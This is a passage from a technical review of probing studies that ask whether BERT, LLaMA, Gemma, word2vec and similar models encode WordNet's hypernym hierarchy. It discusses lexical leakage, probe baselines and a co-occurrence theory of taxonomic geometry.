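Limisiewicz and Mareček's results show that a learned metric can do much more than shrink rogue dimensions. They trained probes on BERT-large, using pairs of nouns and pairs of verbs that occur in the same sentence of English web text. When the probe could learn only one weight per coordinate, which is enough to shrink a rogue dimension, its distances correlated with path distances at 0.560 in the best layer. With a full matrix B, which can also combine coordinates, the correlation was 0.816.

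They then tested how many dimensions the probe needs. Any matrix B can be written as a rotation, a rescaling of each coordinate and a second rotation. The second rotation doesn't change lengths, so they dropped it and learned the other two. Most of the scaling weights fell to almost zero. Of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions, 263 were enough for distance (ρ = 0.805) and 19 for depth (ρ = 0.884). Cao and colleagues summarize this as roughly twenty dimensions for both, which is right only for depth. When Limisiewicz and Mareček added a penalty for using more dimensions, the distance probe still reached ρ = 0.756 with 60 dimensions.

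These correlations may partly reflect memorization. The training and test sentences differ, but common nouns occur in both, and the WordNet distance between two nouns is the same in every sentence because the researchers looked up synsets by dictionary form. B could therefore store the positions of common nouns in WordNet. As a control, the researchers trained probes on random trees. The correlation for distance was only 0.242 even on the training data, which they took as a sign that the probes don't memorize. But each sentence seems to have had its own random tree, which would leave nothing consistent to memorize about any word. The control therefore can't rule out that the probe memorized positions in WordNet.

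### Classifying pairs as ancestor and descendant

A distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show that *bird* is above *owl* rather than below it. To predict direction, researchers train a classifier that takes an ordered pair of vectors and estimates the probability that the first word is an ancestor of the second.

The simplest classifier joins the two vectors end to end and computes a weighted sum:

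s(u, v) = a · u + b · v

This can't represent an is-a relation. Whatever the weights a and b,

s(bird, owl) + s(tool, hammer) = s(bird, hammer) + s(tool, owl)

If the classifier accepts both pairs on the left, it must also accept at least one of the false pairs on the right. It can only learn that words like *bird* and *tool* tend to be ancestors. To check whether two words belong together, it needs either a hidden layer, which makes it a multilayer perceptron, or products of the two words' coordinates.

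Aspillaga and colleagues compared nine models by training a multilayer perceptron on their contextual activations from WordNet's sense-marked definitions. For a synset such as *poodle*, they chose one of its direct or indirect hypernyms, such as *dog*, and a third synset from an unrelated part of WordNet, such as *hammer*. These three synsets give six ordered pairs, and the classifier should accept only the one that has *dog* as an ancestor of *poodle*. In training, the correct pair had the same total weight as the five wrong pairs combined.

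The classifier received a word's vectors from all layers of a model at once. The table gives its F1 scores for a smaller and a larger version of each contextual model. For the larger versions, the last column shows the distance between the tree built from the classifier's answers and the real tree.

| Model | F1, smaller version | F1, larger version | Tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.768 | | 59 |
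| GloVe | 0.788 | | 58 |
| GPT-2 | 0.786 | 0.795 | 55 |
| T5 | 0.816 | 0.815 | 56 |
| ELMo | 0.799 | 0.831 | 53 |
| BERT | 0.824 | 0.818 | 49 |
| RoBERTa | 0.839 | 0.822 | 55 |
| XLNet | 0.831 | 0.821 | 50 |
| ALBERT | 0.818 | 0.823 | 51 |

RoBERTa-base scored highest and word2vec lowest, but the range was narrow. GloVe did as well as the smaller GPT-2. If the F1 score weights correct and wrong pairs equally, a classifier that accepted every pair would score 0.667.

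To build the trees, the researchers took 46 synsets and had the classifier judge every ordered pair. An algorithm then gave each synset except the root a single parent, choosing the tree whose links were closest overall. One measure of closeness was the classifier's confidence, and the other also counted how many ancestors and descendants two synsets appeared to share. The table gives the average result for the two measures. Tree edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn the constructed tree into WordNet's.

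BERT's trees needed 49 changes and word2vec's 59. If each deletion or insertion counts as one change, deleting all 46 synsets and reinserting them would take 92, so even BERT's trees contain many errors. Aspillaga and colleagues observe that the trees capture the main categories but not the finer relations. The choice of training pairs may partly explain this. The third synset always came from an unrelated part of WordNet, so the classifier never had to learn that *owl* is not an ancestor of *eagle*. It could do well by checking whether two words share a topic and which is more general, but rebuilding a tree requires telling parents from siblings.

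### Unequal conditions for static embeddings

The comparison favours the contextual models. Only they had a separate vector for each sense, which probably explains part of the gap, because how many senses a word has affected the static models but made almost no difference to the contextual ones. A definition may also name related concepts, and only a contextual model's activations can reflect them.

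The vectors also differ in size, though this doesn't fully explain the differences in score. With all layers of BERT-base or RoBERTa-base as input, the classifier's first layer has 33 times as many weights as with a static embedding. But RoBERTa-base still scored 0.827 with only its best layer, a vector of 768 numbers. GPT-2's vectors were as large as RoBERTa-base's and did no better than GloVe's.

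Even under these conditions, static embeddings outscored several contextual models in some parts of WordNet. On substances, GloVe scored 0.779, ahead of every contextual model except T5 (0.807). On taxonomic groups, such as biological genera and families, word2vec scored 0.692, BERT 0.480 and GPT-2 0.303. Aspillaga and colleagues read the sentences and suspect that the context hurt the contextual models' performance, because another group's name would often have fitted just as well. In such cases, a vector that depends heavily on its sentence does not identify the group well.

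### Lexical leakage

Aspillaga and colleagues found that concepts with many subclasses were easier to classify. They suggest that the models learn these concepts better because they occur more often and in more varied contexts. Memorization would also produce this pattern. *Animal* is the correct ancestor in many training pairs, so a classifier can learn to predict a match when *animal* comes first, without comparing the two words. Aspillaga and colleagues do not describe any precaution to keep words in the test pairs out of the training pairs.

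This problem, lexical leakage, can greatly inflate accuracy. According to Cao and colleagues, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier with one hidden layer on BERT's activations and tested it on 576 pairs of single-sense words. Accuracy was above 0.90 when only the hypernym was absent from the training data, but below 0.60, close to chance, when both words were absent.

Klubička and Kelleher (2023), in *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, trained a classifier to decide which word in a pair was the hypernym, and measured how well it could do this from one word alone. They used static embeddings and all of WordNet's direct hypernym pairs for which they had vectors. They kept test pairs out of the training data, but words from those pairs could still appear in training as part of other pairs.

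Two of the embeddings were ordinary word2vec and GloVe vectors. For the other two, the researchers trained word2vec and GloVe on 9 million tokens produced by following WordNet's links at random and recording the words along the way. The scores in the table are AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Information available | word2vec, news | GloVe, web text | word2vec, WordNet walks | GloVe, WordNet walks |
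|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.926 | 0.882 |
| One word only | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.841 |
| Both words, random lengths | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.907 | 0.844 |
| Lengths only | 0.504 | 0.500 | 0.529 | 0.662 |

Given one word, the classifier can only learn whether that word is usually a hypernym or a hyponym. This raises its score from 0.5 to about 0.85, and the second word adds only 0.07 to 0.08 for the embeddings trained on ordinary text. Klubička and Kelleher emphasize that this gain shows the classifier picks up something about the pair. But reporting 0.92 without the one-word result would have greatly overstated how much these embeddings reveal about the relation.

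The last two rows concern a vector's length, or norm, which cosine similarity ignores. In the embeddings trained on ordinary text, length alone is practically useless for telling a hypernym from a hyponym, and replacing the real lengths with random ones lowers the score only slightly. Cosine similarity therefore loses little taxonomic information in these embeddings. In GloVe trained on WordNet walks, however, length alone gives a score of 0.662. Hypernyms there have longer vectors than hyponyms, the reverse of a depth probe, which places the root at the origin. Klubička and Kelleher suspect that word frequency causes this, because frequent words often have longer vectors and the walks reflect how often a word serves as a hypernym.

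### A test with unfamiliar words

Cao and colleagues (2026) controlled leakage much more strictly. They divided the dictionary forms of nouns from SemCor into four groups. In each round, they tested the probe on pairs in which both words belonged to one group and trained it on pairs from the other three. If words were paired at random, 6% of the pairs would be available for testing and 56% for training. The remaining 38% would be unusable in that round because they had one word in the test group and the other in a training group. They also removed pairs that occurred in the same sentence.

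For each relation r, their probe learns a matrix W and computes the score

z(r) = uᵀ W(r) v

The probe then chooses the highest-scoring option among hypernymy, hyponymy, the two part–whole relations, synonymy, antonymy and no relation. The score multiplies coordinates of one word by coordinates of the other, which avoids the problem with weighted sums. The researchers also trained the same probe on random vectors with the same number of dimensions and subtracted its F1 score from the original probe's. For instance, LLaMA-3.1-8B had an F1 of 0.49 for hypernymy, or 0.25 after the subtraction.

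The table shows these differences for fastText, ModernBERT-large, LLaMA and LLaDA-8B. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several steps. "Indirect" means two to nine links apart.

| Relation | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponym | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Synonym | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
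| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Indirect hypernym | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Indirect hyponym | −0.16 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

All three contextual models beat fastText on direct hypernyms and hyponyms, so their lead on is-a relations in Aspillaga and colleagues' study probably wasn't due only to leakage. FastText did best on antonyms. The scores are low and get worse with distance. The probe was trained only on direct pairs, and LLaMA's advantage over random vectors was gone for words nine links apart. A probe that recognizes parents evidently doesn't automatically recognize remote ancestors, and comparisons of path distances depend heavily on remote pairs.

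FastText was again at a disadvantage, with one vector per spelling and only 300 dimensions against LLaMA's 4,096. Each of its matrices therefore had 90,000 weights, while each of LLaMA's had almost 17 million. Subtracting the score for random vectors doesn't correct for this, because a larger matrix may extract more from informative vectors even though it can't extract anything about new words from random ones. Still, LLaDA has as many dimensions as LLaMA and did worse than the much smaller ModernBERT, so dimensions alone don't determine the ranking. The contextual vectors were also at a disadvantage, because the main results use only the final layer.

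### Lexical and contextual information

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the probe relies more on the word itself or on its sentence. To remove the word, they replaced it with a mask in ModernBERT and LLaDA. For LLaMA, which processes text from left to right, they instead used the activation of the preceding token. To remove the correct context, they changed the attention step so that the token attended either only to itself or equally to all the tokens available to it. They trained new probes on the altered vectors.

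For direct hypernyms, removing the word lowered LLaMA's score by 0.17 on average, and removing the correct context lowered it by 0.06. In ModernBERT and LLaDA, removing the context had the larger effect (0.15 and 0.17, compared with 0.11 and 0.12 for removing the word). Part of this difference may come from the method, because ModernBERT and LLaDA can use the words on both sides of a mask, while LLaMA, at the token before the target, can use only the words to the target's left.

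LLaMA's results for indirect hypernyms matter most for extraction. Removing the word lowered the score by 0.24, but removing the correct context raised it by 0.07, so the sentence apparently made remote ancestors harder to recognize. Cao and colleagues note that a word and its remote ancestor occur in dissimilar contexts. Their example is *gym*, which shares contextual cues with *building* but hardly any with *object*. If this explanation is right, averaging a word's vectors over many sentences should help a probe find remote ancestors, because it removes what is specific to each sentence. Cao and colleagues didn't test averaged vectors, and neither did Aspillaga and colleagues or Limisiewicz and Mareček.

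### Linear maps from child to parent

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, approached the problem through the model's own predictions. When a model completes a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", it must get from the activation for *Osaka* to something that yields *Japan*. They approximate this step with a linear map:

parent ≈ W · child + b

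W is the average Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the child's activation affect the output. A separate map is computed for each level of a hierarchy and each of five domains (locations, research topics, people, organizations and organisms). Running the map backwards gives each parent a direction in the space of its children. The predicted parent of a word is the one whose direction has the largest inner product with the word's activation.

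The maps were trained and tested on different branches. For locations, they were trained on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on places in Asia and Africa. The table shows the share of correct parents for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels. The comparison method represents each parent by the average activation of its children.

| Domain | Average of the children | Linear map |
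|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Organizations | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The gains fit the idea that plain inner products miss hierarchical information that a learned map can recover. The study had no static baseline, so it doesn't show whether contextual vectors gain more than static ones. The scores also overstate what the model knows, because the researchers kept only items it had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

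Sakata and colleagues also changed the activations, which the other probing studies did not do. For a prompt about Paris, they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany and checked whether Germany became the more probable answer. Such changes worked 57% of the time across the organism items in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's predictions therefore depend on at least some of the information in these directions, which a high probe score alone can't establish. In Qwen3 14B, the maps usually found the right parent too, but the interventions worked much less often.

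The maps worked best with 150 to 250 dimensions, and the relevant dimensions differed between domains. A map from one domain often identified parents in another, but interventions with it mostly failed.

This may explain why studies disagree about whether language models encode WordNet's structure linearly. Aspillaga and colleagues report that linear probes did not recover it and infer that the encoding is non-linear. But if each domain uses its own dimensions, one linear probe for all of WordNet could fail even though the structure within each domain is linear. Limisiewicz and Mareček's linear probe had an easier task because it only compared words within a sentence, which are likely to concern the same topic.

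### Telling the vectors' contribution from the probe's

A linear distance probe can fit a large vocabulary even if the vectors contain no taxonomic structure. If 1,000 nouns have linearly independent vectors of 1,024 numbers, the probe's matrix B can be chosen to move them to any positions, including positions that reproduce WordNet's path distances exactly. Another matrix can reproduce the distances after the nouns are randomly reassigned to places in the tree. A good fit to the training words is therefore not evidence that the vectors contain taxonomic structure.

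To detect memorization, the researcher shuffles the tree by assigning each noun to another noun's place, keeps the same assignment in every sentence, and trains a second probe. Any agreement this probe achieves must come from memorization or from some general property of trees. If the real tree gives a correlation of 0.80 and the shuffled one 0.60, for example, most of the agreement is not evidence of how the model arranges concepts. If the test contains only new words, the shuffled tree should give a correlation near zero, and a clearly higher value would indicate leakage.

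Vectors with more dimensions make memorization easier. A linear probe on 300-dimensional vectors, such as those from word2vec, can assign arbitrary positions to only about 300 nouns. A fair comparison uses the same number of dimensions for both kinds of vectors, for example by reducing the contextual vectors to 300 with PCA fitted without the test words. Limiting the number of rows in B is not enough, because a matrix with 100 rows has 102,400 weights for 1,024-dimensional vectors but only 30,000 for 300-dimensional ones.

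Testing a probe on new words may still be too easy if their close relatives remain in the training data. If the probe has learned where *robin* belongs and *sparrow* has a similar vector, it will put *sparrow* in about the right place. Holding out all birds prevents this, but the result can be hard to interpret. A probe trained only on plants and tools was not trained to preserve the dimensions that separate birds from fish, so it may fail even if the vectors separate them well. Reporting results for both held-out words and held-out branches shows how much performance depends on having related words in the training data.

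An untrained copy of the language model is another useful baseline. Its random weights still give each word a distinctive vector, so its score shows how well a probe can do from the word's identity alone. Probing the model at several points during training could then show when taxonomic structure appears. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, address the broader question of how such representations develop, starting from the observation that children first learn to categorize speech sounds, then to identify words and combine them.

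## Why co-occurrence alone can produce a taxonomy-like geometry

Word2vec and GloVe match parts of WordNet about as well as some contextual models do, although they learn only from which words occur near one another. Nava and Wyart explain that this can happen because words that are close in WordNet also tend to occur near each other in text. A method that turns co-occurrence statistics into vectors will therefore arrange words roughly as WordNet does. Their theory also predicts that the strongest directions among the vectors separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, and that weaker directions separate finer ones.

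### From co-occurrence to distance

The theory uses a close relative of pointwise mutual information (PMI), computed from the same co-occurrence probabilities. The matrix M* has the entries

M*(i, j) = 2 · [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)] = 2 tanh(PMI(i, j) / 2)

Like PMI, M* is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and the two measures are nearly equal near 0. A pair that occurs together four times as often as by chance has a PMI of 1.39 and an M* of 1.2. M* stays between −2 and 2, whereas the PMI of a pair that never occurs together is minus infinity.

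Nava and Wyart chose M* because of an earlier result by Karkada and colleagues. With a simplified version of word2vec's loss, training finds the vectors whose inner products come closest to the entries of M*. These vectors have a known form. An eigenvector of M* is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M* only stretches, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor. Each eigenvector φ with a positive eigenvalue supplies one coordinate:

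coordinate of word i = √λ · φ(i)

The theory then assumes that M*(i, j) = f(d), where d is the path distance between words i and j, and f is positive and falls as d grows. To check this, the researchers counted how often nouns occurred near one another in English Wikipedia and averaged M* over 5,000 sampled pairs at each distance from 0 to 6. The average fell roughly exponentially, and they fitted the curve f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d). The table converts the curve's values into ratios to chance and into cosines.

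| Path distance | f(d) | Co-occurrence relative to chance | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.967 | 120 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.572 | 1.80 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 0.166 | 1.18 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 1.05 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 1.01 | 0.007 |

Every word's vector has a squared length of f(0), and two words at distance d have an inner product of f(d), so their cosine is f(d)/f(0). If the assumption held exactly and the vectors kept every coordinate, cosine distance would rank all pairs in the same order as path distance, and Spearman's ρ would be 1.

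Real vectors fall well short of this because f describes only the average pair, and associated words such as *strawberry* and *cream* occur together more often than their path distance predicts. The predicted cosines for three and four links differ by less than 0.02, so even a weak association can reverse their order. The theory therefore predicts better agreement with WordNet for close relatives than for distant ones.

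The decay itself seems robust. It also appeared when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs whose closest shared hypernym was at the same depth, so it doesn't arise merely because close pairs share more specific hypernyms.

### Why the strongest directions split the tree

Nava and Wyart prove two theorems for regular trees, in which every branching point has two children and all branches are equally long. According to the first, one can choose the eigenvectors of M* so that each is either a depth eigenvector or a split eigenvector. A depth eigenvector has the same value for all words at the same level. A split eigenvector belongs to one branching point, has opposite values on the two branches below that point, and is zero everywhere else.

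This follows from the symmetry of the seven-word tree, in which *flower* and *tree* are equally far from every other word. Multiplying M* by a list with 1 for *flower*, −1 for *tree* and 0 for the rest gives f(4) − f(4) = 0 for *bird*, and the same cancellation occurs for every word except *flower* and *tree*. For *flower* the result is f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, and for *tree* it is −1.80. The result is 1.80 times the original list, so the list is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.80.

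The second theorem concerns the order of the eigenvalues. The largest belongs to a depth eigenvector whose values all have the same sign, as must be true for any matrix of this kind with only positive entries. When we compare the strongest split eigenvector at each branching point, the eigenvalue at a higher branching point is never smaller than the eigenvalue at a lower one.

The seven-word tree shows why a split's eigenvalue is at least as large as that of any split below it. The split at *organism* combines two contrasts, *plant* against *animal* and the children of *plant* against the children of *animal*. For these contrasts, M* reduces to a small matrix with the rows (1.80, 0.74) and (0.74, 2.11). Its upper left entry is the eigenvalue of the *flower*–*tree* split. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix can't be smaller than any entry on its diagonal, so the split at *organism*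 must have an eigenvalue of at least 1.80. Its actual eigenvalue is 2.71. The same argument applies to deeper trees, because the matrix for a lower split forms a corner of the matrix for a higher one.

The fitted curve gives the whole tree these seven eigenvalues and eigenvectors:

| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish | Separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
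| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | no branches |
| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 | plants from animals |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | *flower* from *tree* |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | *bird* from *fish* |
| 1.73 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | top level from bottom level |
| 1.20 | 0 | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | *plant* and *animal* from their own children |
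| 1.06 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | middle level from the others |

Vectors with only the first two coordinates would distinguish plants from animals but would be identical for *flower* and *tree*. Word2vec models with few dimensions should therefore lose fine distinctions before broad ones.

Noise also affects the fine distinctions more than the broad ones. The eigenvalue for the plant–animal split differs from the closest other eigenvalue by 0.76, while those for *flower*–*tree* and *bird*–*fish* are equal and only 0.07 above the next one. Small fluctuations can therefore mix the third, fourth and fifth directions. Suppose texts mention birds nesting in trees so often that M* for *bird* and *tree* is 0.5 instead of 0.014. Their cosine becomes 0.25, three times that of *bird* and *fish*, which wrongly places *bird* closer to *tree* than to *fish*. The second-strongest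 direction still separates all the plants from all the animals. Vectors can thus have the predicted leading directions even when the similarities of individual pairs don't match the taxonomy.

### Tests on trees sampled from WordNet

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart built vectors from the Wikipedia counts and compared their eigenvectors with the predicted ones. They sampled regular trees of 15 words each from the vocabulary left after they filtered out ambiguous words. Only 21 synsets had enough descendants, and they sampled up to 5,000 trees for each.

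The comparison covers the space spanned by several leading eigenvectors at once, because equal eigenvalues leave the individual directions undetermined. If U contains the k strongest measured eigenvectors and V the k strongest predicted ones, the agreement is

g(k) = (1/k) · ‖UᵀV‖²

where ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV. The agreement is 1 if both sets span the same space. If they share one of two directions and the other two are at right angles, g(2) is 0.5. Random directions would give an average of k/15, or 0.13 for k = 2.

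Agreement was well above that for shuffled words, for trees of both organisms and cognitive concepts. It also exceeded the stricter baseline that shuffles vectors only within a tree. An alternative curve, f(d) = 1.967 · (1 + d)^(−2.153), gave similar results. With trees of seven words, 144 synsets qualified, and most exceeded the stricter baseline.

A language model has one unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores each token as the next output by taking the inner product of that token's vector with the final activation. Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors also matched the predicted directions much better than shuffled ones did, both with whitening and with centering alone. Like word2vec vectors, unembedding vectors are the same in every context, so this result extends the theory to another set of static vectors.

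In the control experiment on isolated words in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, agreement exceeded both baselines but was much weaker than for the unembedding vectors. The isolated input, the single layer and any remaining rogue dimensions could each have lowered the agreement, so this result doesn't show that contextual activations represent the taxonomy worse in general.

### Orthogonal components in Gemma's concept vectors

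Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, had already found hierarchical structure in Gemma's unembedding vectors. They explained it by how adding a concept vector to the model's final activation should change word probabilities. Adding the vector for *animal* should make all animal words more probable without favouring birds over mammals. If it favoured birds, it would represent a mixture of *animal* and *bird*.

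Let ℓ be a concept vector and g(y) the whitened unembedding vector of token y. Adding ℓ to the final activation, transformed to match the whitened vectors, changes the log odds between tokens y and z by

ℓ · [g(y) − g(z)]

For the change to be zero whenever y and z are both animals, ℓ(animal) must have the same inner product with every animal word. Park and colleagues prove that perfect concept vectors of this kind would satisfy

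ℓ(animal) · [ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal)] = 0

The vector for *bird* is then the vector for *animal* plus a component at right angles to it. For example, *animal* could be (2, 0, 0), *bird* (2, 1, 0) and *fish* (2, 0, 1). *Bird* and *fish* have a cosine of 0.8 because both contain the *animal* vector.

They estimated such vectors for 593 noun synsets, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, counting singular and plural forms and the words of all the synset's descendants. For each synset, they used 70% of the words to find a direction along which those words had similar, high values. On a scale where members of the category should score 1 and other words 0, the remaining 30% scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors, the held-out words also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that the vectors contain category information that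 generalizes to new words.

They also checked whether the vectors change only the intended concept. Adding the direction from *plant* to *animal* changed the log odds between plant and animal words by 5.13 on average, and those between mammal and reptile words by −0.06. But the second figure has a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile could easily change more than threefold. The check also isn't independent evidence about the model's behaviour, because by the formula above, the change depends only on the concept vector and the unembedding vectors, so it is the same for every input text.

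To test orthogonality directly, they computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the component its child adds. The cosine was close to 0 for the real vectors and far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a random synset.

### How much the orthogonality shows

A random parent makes a weak baseline. If two concept vectors are orthogonal and have equal length, subtracting one from the other gives a difference whose cosine with the subtracted vector is −0.71. When a parent's vector is subtracted from its child's, a cosine near 0 therefore means that the child's vector contains the parent's in full, not that the two are unrelated.

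Overlapping word lists can produce this geometry without any learned structure. Let the concept vector for *animal* be the average of the word vectors for *animal*, *bird* and *fish*, and let the concept vector for *bird* be its own word vector. Suppose the three word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, as random vectors nearly are in high dimensions. The inner product of the two concept vectors is then 1/3, and so is the squared length of the *animal* concept vector. The difference between the *bird* and *animal* concept vectors is therefore exactly orthogonal to the *animal* concept vector, although the word vectors contain no information about animals. If the inner products come from the fitted co-occurrence curve instead, the cosine between that difference and the *animal* concept vector is −0.04.

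Park and colleagues recognized this problem and repeated the test with a separate random 70% of the words for each synset, so that a child's words were no longer a subset of its parent's. Real vectors still gave cosines near 0, while shuffled vectors gave about −0.2. Averages of unrelated vectors should give roughly that value, since the expected cosine is −0.24 for a child category with half as many words as its parent. The difference between 0 and −0.2 is therefore the part of the orthogonality result that reflects meaning.

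*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports near-orthogonality for nonsense categories, such as one containing *toaster*, *penguin* and *jelly*, and even for untrained unembedding vectors. It reports the same for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. It attributes these results to whitening, which pushes token vectors towards right angles. With at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make the vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy then has the predicted geometry. Gemma has 256,128 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, but random vectors of that size still have cosines of only about ±0.02.

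This is a strong objection to treating orthogonality alone as evidence of a learned hierarchy, but it is weaker against the evidence from held-out words. A direction fitted to *toaster* and *penguin* would not be expected to pick out the other words in the same nonsense category, and with the shuffled vectors it did not.

Nava and Wyart accept that the hierarchical structure is real but dispute the functional explanation. They built artificial vectors whose inner products follow f(d) on the WordNet tree and estimated concept vectors from them, again with separate 70% samples. The component that each child vector added to its parent vector was nearly orthogonal to the parent vector, as in Gemma. No language model was involved, so the pattern doesn't require a mechanism that a model develops specifically for hierarchies.

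The artificial vectors have WordNet's distances built in, so this experiment alone can't show that text produces the geometry. That claim also depends on the decay measured in Wikipedia. The experiment shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, but not that it causes the pattern in Gemma. Nava and Wyart go further than their evidence when they conclude that the organization "is not driven by" its usefulness. A model trained to predict text has to reproduce which words occur together, so the statistical and functional explanations could both be right.

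Concept vectors also differ from the word-level vectors in a plain comparison with WordNet, because the researcher needs WordNet's member lists to compute concept vectors. In the fitted model, the word vector for *bird* contains only 29% of the word vector for *animal*. The orthogonality result therefore can't replace a correlation between word distances and path distances.

### What the theory leaves unexplained

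The theory explains why static vectors would reflect WordNet, but not why they would do so better than contextual activations. It makes no prediction for the vectors inside a transformer, and Nava and Wyart describe extending it to transformer training as an open challenge. The theory also doesn't cover ambiguous words.

Even its word2vec vectors are unusual. The researchers computed them directly from the eigenvectors of M* instead of training them in the normal way, and kept 2,048 coordinates, where ordinary word2vec models often have 300. Before counting, they also deleted every word that WordNet doesn't list as a noun, including *the* and *of*. A window of 16 remaining words can therefore cover a much longer stretch of the original text, and its counts contain little grammatical information. An ordinary word2vec model is trained on the full text, so it may represent more grammatical information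 and fewer fine taxonomic splits.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis of next-token prediction based on a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise, and each column's mean is then subtracted. In the paper's simplified model of training, the leading directions of this matrix determine the word and context vectors, and training learns the stronger directions first.

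One example uses sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is" followed by a plant. The strongest direction separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. The theory of Nava and Wyart predicts the same coarse-to-fine order, which may explain why Gemma's unembedding vectors fit that theory. But the proof assumes that every context vector can be adjusted freely, whereas in a real model the network has to compute it. The proof also requires at least as many dimensions as vocabulary items, far more than Gemma has.

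### Does next-token prediction add grammar and position?

Even if word2vec training and next-token prediction both favour taxonomic structure, contextual activations might match WordNet less closely than word2vec vectors do because the activations also contain other information. To predict the word after *owl*, a model needs information about whether *owl* is the subject of the sentence, whether a verb has already appeared and where the sentence might end. Word2vec needs little of this information because its usual training ignores word order within the context window. The hypothesis is that next-token prediction adds grammatical and positional information to activations, which changes the distances between words.

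Some evidence suggests that grammar accumulates in contextual vectors. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) compared a recurrent language model's vectors during training with those of other networks, including one that labels parts of speech. The model learned part of speech before topic. As training went on, its recurrent layers, which process context, became more similar to the part-of-speech network, while its embedding layers became less similar. This is consistent with grammar accumulating in contextual vectors, but the model was not a transformer.

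Two results for transformers fit this picture. Houghton and colleagues found that a grammatical-class component grows across the layers, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions respond to full stops and first positions.

The second half of the hypothesis has less support. The most direct evidence is that LLaMA's activations became better at identifying remote ancestors when Cao and colleagues removed the correct context. But that result came from a trained probe, and the removed context contained topical as well as grammatical information. The weak agreement in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama also fits the hypothesis, but it could have the other causes already mentioned.

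Information about grammar and position could obscure taxonomic structure in cosine similarities without removing it from the activations. The concept vectors of Park and colleagues cover only the final layer and single tokens. Sakata and colleagues extended the search to intermediate layers and to multi-token names such as *Babe Ruth*, and their learned maps recovered parent concepts there.

The hypothesis also predicts that the damage depends on how the researcher extracts the vectors. Centering removes whatever all the nouns on a list share, so grammar can still affect which pairs are close only through differences among the nouns, such as singular versus plural or mass versus count. Averaging over many sentences cancels most of the information about position and sentence structure. If grammar and position are the main problem, contextual vectors should do worst with a single sentence per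 word and recover much of the loss with centered averages.

A direct test would be to find the directions in a model's activations that predict part of speech, grammatical role and position, remove them, and measure whether the correlation with path distance rises. Removing the same number of random directions would serve as a control. Comparing training objectives fairly would also require training word2vec and the language model on the same text, which none of the studies discussed here did when comparing distances with WordNet.
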